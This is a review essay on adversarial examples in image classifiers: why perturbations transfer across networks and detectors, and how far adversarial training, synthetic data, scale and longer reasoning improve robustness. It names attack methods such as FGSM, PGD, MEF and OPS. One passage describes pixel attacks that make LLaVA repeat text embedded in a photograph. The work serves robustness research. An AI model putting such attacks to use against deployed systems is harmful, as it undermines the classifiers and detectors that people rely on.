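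A proof by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, implies that perturbations can transfer between networks without matching overlaps. Suppose one network computes w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of values in its last hidden layer. A second network replaces φ(x) with Q⁻¹φ(x) and w with Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and every input perturbation transfers perfectly. But if Q stretches the hidden space as well as rotating it, the overlaps between directions change. Trained networks may rarely differ in this way, so similar overlaps could still accompany transfer in practice.

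Perturbations added directly to the hidden values transfer less well. A change δ shifts the first network's output by w·δ but the second's by w·Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best attack on the first network typically has only about 4% as much effect on the second, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that among ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds, perturbations of the pixels transferred well, while perturbations of hidden layers almost never did, apart from occasional successes at the first layer. The networks had evidently learned to respond to similar patterns in the pixels but represented them differently in their hidden layers.

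### From convolutional networks to transformers

Published transfer rates are hard to compare because researchers use different models and perturbation budgets. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred attacks and tested them under one protocol. They usually made the perturbations on a ResNet-50, with a max-norm budget of 16/255, well above what robustness tests on ImageNet usually allow. The table shows how often five of the attacks caused an error in the ResNet-50, in another convolutional network (VGG-16) and in a vision transformer (ViT).

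| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| The same with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Taking more steps made the attack nearly perfect on the ResNet-50 but less successful on the other two networks. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the source model. Momentum, which carries over part of the earlier gradients, reduces this overfitting. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high even if the image changes slightly, and OPS combines many random transformations and perturbations. Both methods favour perturbations that do not depend on the exact details of one network.

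The budget and the networks were the same throughout, so the rise from 7.5% to 90.6% on the transformer came entirely from the choice of attack. The two kinds of network shared weaknesses that the simpler attack missed. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two models have different weaknesses.

Making a second model give a particular wrong label is harder than making it give any wrong label. The best of nine attacks that transform the input produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16 and 41.5% for the transformer. OPS succeeded on only 13.0% for the transformer. These results limit the 2014 observation that models agree on wrong labels, which was about errors where the attacker had not chosen the label.

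### Sixty deepfake detectors

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested which similarities between models matter. They trained 60 networks to tell manipulated faces from real ones, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images. They then attacked 2,000 manipulated images on every detector with two methods: a version of AutoAttack, and a Carlini–Wagner attack averaged over small rotations, shifts and other changes to the image. This produced 240,000 perturbed images.

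Both attacks fooled the source detector more than 99% of the time, but on average only 7.2% of the AutoAttack images and 19.5% of the Carlini–Wagner images fooled another detector. The next table shows the increase in transfer rate, in percentage points, when two detectors shared a property, with the other properties matched.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
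| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Both the training data and the model's design therefore affect transfer, and which matters more depends on the attack. Mamede and colleagues suggest that models with similar designs may respond alike to small changes to an image, while shared data may lead models with different designs to learn the same non-robust cues. They did not measure gradients or features to check this.

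Averages also understate how vulnerable a detector is to an attacker with many source models. For each image, the researchers checked whether any of the perturbed copies fooled the target. Even excluding source models that shared the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images, at least one copy fooled it for 64.5% of images. That figure is an upper bound, because a real attacker would need feedback from the target to know which copy works. Each image also had at least 60 copies, so some successes may be luck rather than evidence of a shared weakness.

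### Hand-designed features and vision-language models

Perturbations computed using a neural network can also affect classifiers that do not learn their own features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked a VGG-16 and passed the altered CIFAR-10 images to classifiers that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each cell of an image. With a budget of 4/255 and one typical HOG setting, FGSM lowered a linear SVM's accuracy from 42% to 27%.

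Some of the larger drops in accuracy are less reliable because Hsain and colleagues measured them on the training images. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 54% on those images but only 27% in cross-validation, so part of its drop under attack may have occurred because the perturbed images no longer matched the ones it had memorised. They also did not test random noise of the same size, which could disturb edges too.

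FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and setting. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD overfits to the VGG-16, as repeated FGSM does to the ResNet-50 in the review. Another possible reason is that FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, while PGD can change many pixels by less.

Perturbations transfer unevenly between vision-language models that match pictures with text. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), perturbations made on a transformer version of CLIP succeeded about 84% of the time on a convolutional version. On ALBEF, a different vision-language model, they succeeded 32% of the time when the task was to find the text for a picture and 50% when it was to find the picture for a text. In this case, sharing a training method and data seems to have mattered more than sharing a network design.

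*Revisiting CroPA* (2025) found that targeted attacks transfer much better between models with similar image encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. One explanation, from *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), is that different encoders rely on different regions of the same picture, so a perturbation that disturbs the regions one encoder relies on may miss those another relies on.

Transfer also depends on the source model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made on adversarially trained networks transfer more widely than those made on ordinary ones. Ordinary networks tend to rely on small regions of the image that other designs may ignore. But perturbations transfer well between closely related designs, such as a small and a large vision transformer, even after ordinary training.

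### Which explanation fits best?

The feature explanation best accounts for why perturbations transfer between some models but not others. Models that learn the same predictive patterns should share weaknesses even if their internal representations differ, as the ten ResNet-18 networks did. Transfer should fail when models learn different patterns, as it did for the digits with altered central pixels. Training data, pretraining and network design all influence which patterns a model learns, so transfer should depend on all three, as it did among the deepfake detectors.

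The linear explanation also accounts for why a perturbation can transfer without exactly matching the second model's gradient. But if every network closely resembled the same linear classifier, attacks should transfer readily between any two accurate models for the same task, and often they do not. The high-dimension explanations imply that most images have errors nearby, but not that two models make the same errors. Boundary tilting can explain transfer if the tilt comes from low-variance patterns in shared data, but not if it is left over from the initial weights, which differ from run to run. The superposition explanation fits the toy models well, but nobody has shown that similar overlaps cause transfer between full-size classifiers.

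The feature explanation is hard to disprove because researchers can always attribute successful transfer to shared features and failed transfer to different ones. Ilyas and colleagues reduced this problem by separately measuring how well each design learned from the perturbations and how often attacks fooled it. Repeating their test with many more designs, including transformers, and with the stronger attacks from the 2026 review would show how much transfer can be predicted from shared features.

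## Can training remove the weakness?

Perturbations exploit patterns that a model has learned, so an obvious remedy is to change what it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with adversarial training in their 2014 paper, and it is still the main defence. On CIFAR-10, it has raised robust accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255 from about 46% in 2017 to about 75%. Networks have become much harder to fool, but the weakness remains and each further gain requires more computation.

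### The worst-case loss of a linear model

For logistic regression, algebra gives the loss on the worst perturbation without any attack. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), where y is +1 or −1 and b is a constant. The worst perturbation, −y·ε·sign(w), lowers y·w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Substituting this gives

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

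Goodfellow and colleagues compared this loss with L1 weight decay, a common form of regularisation that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss. Both discourage large weights. But adversarial training puts the penalty inside the exponential, so its effect depends on how well the model classifies each image. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 2:

| y × score | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
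| −5 (badly wrong) | 5.01 | 7.00 | 1.99 |
| 1 (barely right) | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| 10 (clearly right) | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Weight decay with a coefficient of ε would add 2 to the loss in every row. The adversarial penalty almost vanishes once the model classifies an image by a wide margin. It stays near full strength on images that the model gets wrong, so it can worsen the fit of a model that already fits its training data poorly.

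In deep networks, weight decay overestimates the possible damage by even more. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied weight decay to the first layer, a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve accuracy on new digits.

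### Training on FGSM examples

A deep network has no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the worst case with FGSM. They minimised

½·loss(x) + ½·loss(x + ε·sign(g))

and recomputed the input gradient g at every training step. Their first aim was better accuracy on ordinary digits. The error rate of a maxout network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000.

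They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used its error on perturbed validation images to decide when to stop training. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error rate of 1.14%. With it, four training runs reached 0.77% and a fifth reached 0.83%, averaging 0.782%. That was the best published result for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though the difference from an earlier result of 0.79% was not statistically significant.

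Adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when the network misclassified these perturbed inputs, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Perturbations made on the original network caused errors in the new one 19.6% of the time, while those made on the new network caused errors in the original 40.9% of the time.

Training on random noise did not produce the same benefit, because noisy images seldom cause the errors that training needs to correct. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one control network on images with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on images with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. On FGSM examples, the two networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, close to the original network's 89.4%.

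The 17.9% figure comes from the same one-step attack that the network had trained on, so it gives little information about stronger attacks.

### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of adversarial training without reference to any particular attack. With θ for the network's weights, they wanted to

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

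The attacker chooses the perturbation that gives the inner maximum, and the trainer chooses the weights that give the outer minimum. If the loss on every image is small even at the inner maximum, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. FGSM training simplifies the problem by treating the loss as linear within the perturbation budget.

In practice, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD:

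1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights.
3. Compute how the loss on the perturbed images changes with the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and repeat with a new batch.

Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with ReLUs are not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

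PGD replaced FGSM in training because networks trained on large FGSM perturbations suffered catastrophic overfitting, meaning they resisted FGSM but not PGD. For small perturbations, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

Network size also mattered, because separating the boxes of allowed perturbations around points takes a more complex boundary than separating the points themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small MNIST network against PGD, it gave the same answer for every image, even though the same network was accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks reached a lower worst-case loss.

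"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its best MNIST network classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, which could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The paper concludes that robust networks "may be within current reach".

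### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Progress since then has been substantial but has slowed. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and its newest entry dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) has the top CIFAR-10 figure, 75.28%. It improved on the 73.71% that *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached earlier that year. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) came close to the record with a different design and higher clean accuracy. The table also includes two earlier leaderboard entries listed in *Auto-ART* (2026) and the 2023 leader that Wu and colleagues used for comparison.

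| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Wide ResNet (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16, synthetic images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | Modified WideResNet, synthetic images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same design with MeanSparse (Amini and colleagues) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
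| 2025 | Large vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2017 figure comes from 20 steps of PGD. AutoAttack usually finds a few more errors, so the true improvement is probably slightly larger than the table shows.

Amini and colleagues add a step called MeanSparse to a network after adversarial training. For each channel of each layer, they compute the mean and standard deviation over the training images. They then replace any value close enough to the mean with the mean itself. This discards small variations that carry little information about the label but that an attacker can use. The replacement also makes the gradient zero near the mean, so an attack designed specifically for MeanSparse might find further errors.

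On ImageNet, with the smaller budget of 4/255, MeanSparse raised the leaderboard's top robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12%. Outside the leaderboard, a giant vision transformer trained on web-scale data beat the earlier max-norm record by 11.4 percentage points, which implies a robust accuracy of about 71%.

### Synthetic images, model size and compute

Much of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from synthetic images. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, but diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can supply millions more. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. With original images alone, the network had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and a robust accuracy of 56.9% under PGD. With 90% synthetic images, from a pool of 50 million, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on synthetic images alone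 did almost as well.

A diffusion model's internal representations can also help train robust classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) used them as an extra training signal alongside the synthetic images. For one WideResNet, this raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 93.2% and robust accuracy from 67.3% to 67.9%.

Larger networks and longer training brought smaller improvements. Wu and colleagues' base vision transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 passes through the data and 72.5% after 6,000. A larger transformer reached 72.2% after 2,000 passes and 75.0% after 10,000.

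A larger network helps only if it also sees enough data. Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier researchers had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small for the computation they had. With the same amount of training computation as the previous leader, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.6%, about one percentage point more than the leader's network with 267 million. This inefficiency matters because a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

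### The cost in clean accuracy

Making a network robust usually lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel measured this drop for all 186 networks on the leaderboard, using published accuracies for ordinarily trained networks. The table gives the average drop in percentage points. The middle column includes only robust networks for which he could find the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

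| Dataset and budget | Shortfall against the same design | Shortfall against the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm 8/255 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, max norm 8/255 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, max norm 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The middle column gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have better designs. The estimate is still approximate, since the published accuracies come from different training recipes and the CIFAR-100 average covers only ten networks.

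Trainers can partly control the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. A popular method called TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when perturbing an image changes the model's answer, and a number β sets the penalty's weight. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% with little change in robust accuracy, which stayed between 70.7% and 71.3%.

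Clean and robust accuracy can also rise together. Synthetic training images raised each by about 17 points, so a good part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10 comes from a shortage of training images rather than an unavoidable conflict.

### Why robustness takes more data

A simple case shows why robust classifiers need more training examples. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 4. A learner uses a single labelled example as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing the signs if the example came from the second class. This classifier is about 99.9% accurate on new inputs, because each value gives a little evidence about the class and the evidence adds up over thousands of values.

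However, most of each weight is noise, and an attacker can exploit every weight, informative or not. If the attacker can change each input value by 0.5, robust accuracy is only about 2%. Averaging 100 examples makes the noise in the weights ten times smaller, and robust accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that no learning method can avoid this problem on data of this kind. When the noise is near the highest level at which one example gives good accuracy, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly like √n, where n is the number of input values. The theorem concerns Gaussian data, so it doesn't show how many photographs a network needs, but it is consistent with the large effect of synthetic images on CIFAR-10.

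### A ceiling near 90%

If more data and larger networks help, enough of both might solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the scale of training:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E stays the same. The researchers also let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images, to estimate what would happen if these were as good as real ones.

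The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The best network in the experiments needed a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends about a billionfold beyond the tested range. A better training method or network design could also change the formula's constants.

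The researchers then checked whether people could do better. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled the perturbed versions of these images, and later the originals. Assuming people would label all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

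They judged 727 of the perturbed images to be invalid, meaning that the original label no longer clearly fitted. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One perturbed image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. Invalid images are not strictly adversarial examples, because the perturbation has changed the true label. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%.

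The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The raters also misclassified some of the unperturbed originals, which are blurry at 32 by 32 pixels, so the perturbations caused only some of their errors. Still, the study shows that the standard benchmark includes some perturbed images that no classifier should be expected to give their original labels.

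### Do small perturbations sway people?

Whether a perturbation affects people seems to depend on the network used to make it. Bartoldson and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments. Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations made on ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations with a small Euclidean norm could change how people classified ImageNet pictures, and did so more easily when the attacked network was robust. In that case, having more time to look did not necessarily help people.

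One interpretation is that adversarial training makes networks rely on the same patterns as people, so that fooling the network requires changing what people see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how far this similarity goes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, so one might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

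The four networks correctly predicted individual choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants did so 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks' average had to be about 50%, because whenever two networks disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the person. The informative result is that none of the four matched people's choices noticeably better than the others.

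Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a better measure. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose difficult pictures, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. But resisting small perturbations does not make a network classify pictures as people do.

### More ordinary training data

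Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so it would help if ordinary training on enough data made networks robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training images was associated with an attack success rate about 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in weights with a rate 13.4 points lower. Models with more weights also tended to have more training data, so these figures do not cleanly separate the two effects.

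At that rate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would lower attack success by only about 13 points. Data quality also mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection, and models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust.

These attacks covered pictures with visible geometric masks, added noise or blur, or changed the artistic style, rather than using small, optimised perturbations. Zimmerli and colleagues therefore measured a broader kind of robustness, and a model that does well on their tests could still fail against PGD.

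Fine-tuning on masked pictures helped a ResNet-50 with new mask shapes but not with new colours. Six people classified more than 93% of masked pictures correctly, even with the most opaque masks. Training a network against one kind of change does not necessarily protect it against another that people handle just as easily.

### More computation at inference

Another approach is to let a trained model reason for longer about each input. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues found longer reasoning made language models more resistant to many text attacks. Perturbed images were harder to resist. Image attacks on one of OpenAI's early reasoning models succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% with the longest reasoning tested.

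McDonald and colleagues proposed that extra computation helps only if the model can already make some sense of the attacked input. They compared three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA: one with no adversarial training, one with an adversarially trained image encoder, and one with adversarial training throughout. They asked each version to describe a photograph containing written text, and used PGD to alter the pixels to make the model repeat that text. In half the tests, they also prompted the model to ignore any text in the picture.

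The table shows the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher number means that the model was further from giving the attacker's answer.

| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Image encoder only | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Throughout | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction greatly helped the most robust model and did nothing for the other two. The figures average only two runs, but a reasoning model showed the same pattern. Longer reasoning gave it little protection until McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder. Extra computation at inference therefore supplements adversarial training but does not replace it.

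Successful attacks on the most robust model began to change the picture's content, as with the invalid CIFAR-10 images. PGD had to give a football a visibly cube-like shape before this model classified it as a cube, whereas noise was enough to fool the model with no adversarial training.

### What the explanations predict about a cure

Goodfellow and colleagues expected more nonlinear models to cure the weakness once researchers had better ways to train them, but this has not happened. The leading networks are wide ResNets and vision transformers of fairly standard design, and adversarial training makes networks more linear near the data. The paper's formula for adversarial training of logistic regression was a better guide to these results than its forecast, because the formula penalises the size of the weights rather than the model's linearity.

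According to the feature explanation, adversarial training works by making predictive but fragile patterns useless, so it should lower clean accuracy, and it nearly always does. But the explanation does not predict how large the drop should be, and the drop is smaller when the network has more data from which to learn robust patterns. Amini and colleagues suggest that non-robust features remain in a weaker form after adversarial training, which would help explain why removing small variations afterwards raises robust accuracy.

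Stutz and colleagues found that more ordinary data was not enough to straighten the decision boundary, as it should be if overfitting tilts it. The version of the boundary explanation that stresses unused dimensions fits this result better. Natural images contain almost no information about directions that leave the data manifold, but adversarial training supplies examples in those directions. This would explain why millions of extra images help so much when training also perturbs them.

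The inevitability theorems imply a limit that no training could overcome. The ceiling near 90% is not evidence for that limit, because it comes from a formula fitted to one training method, and some of the remaining errors are on images whose true label has changed. A more useful prediction comes from *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which argues that networks cannot become fully robust until their class regions have about as few dimensions as natural images do. The class regions of even the most robust networks tested still have far more dimensions than that. This is consistent with the networks' remaining errors, but nobody has shown that lowering the dimension directly would remove those errors.

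If superposition is the cause, a robust network must either store fewer features or have more room for them. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed and larger ones did better, which fits this prediction. But small networks would also struggle if robust classification were harder for any other reason. Capacity was not the only limit, since a network with 79 million weights beat one with 267 million.
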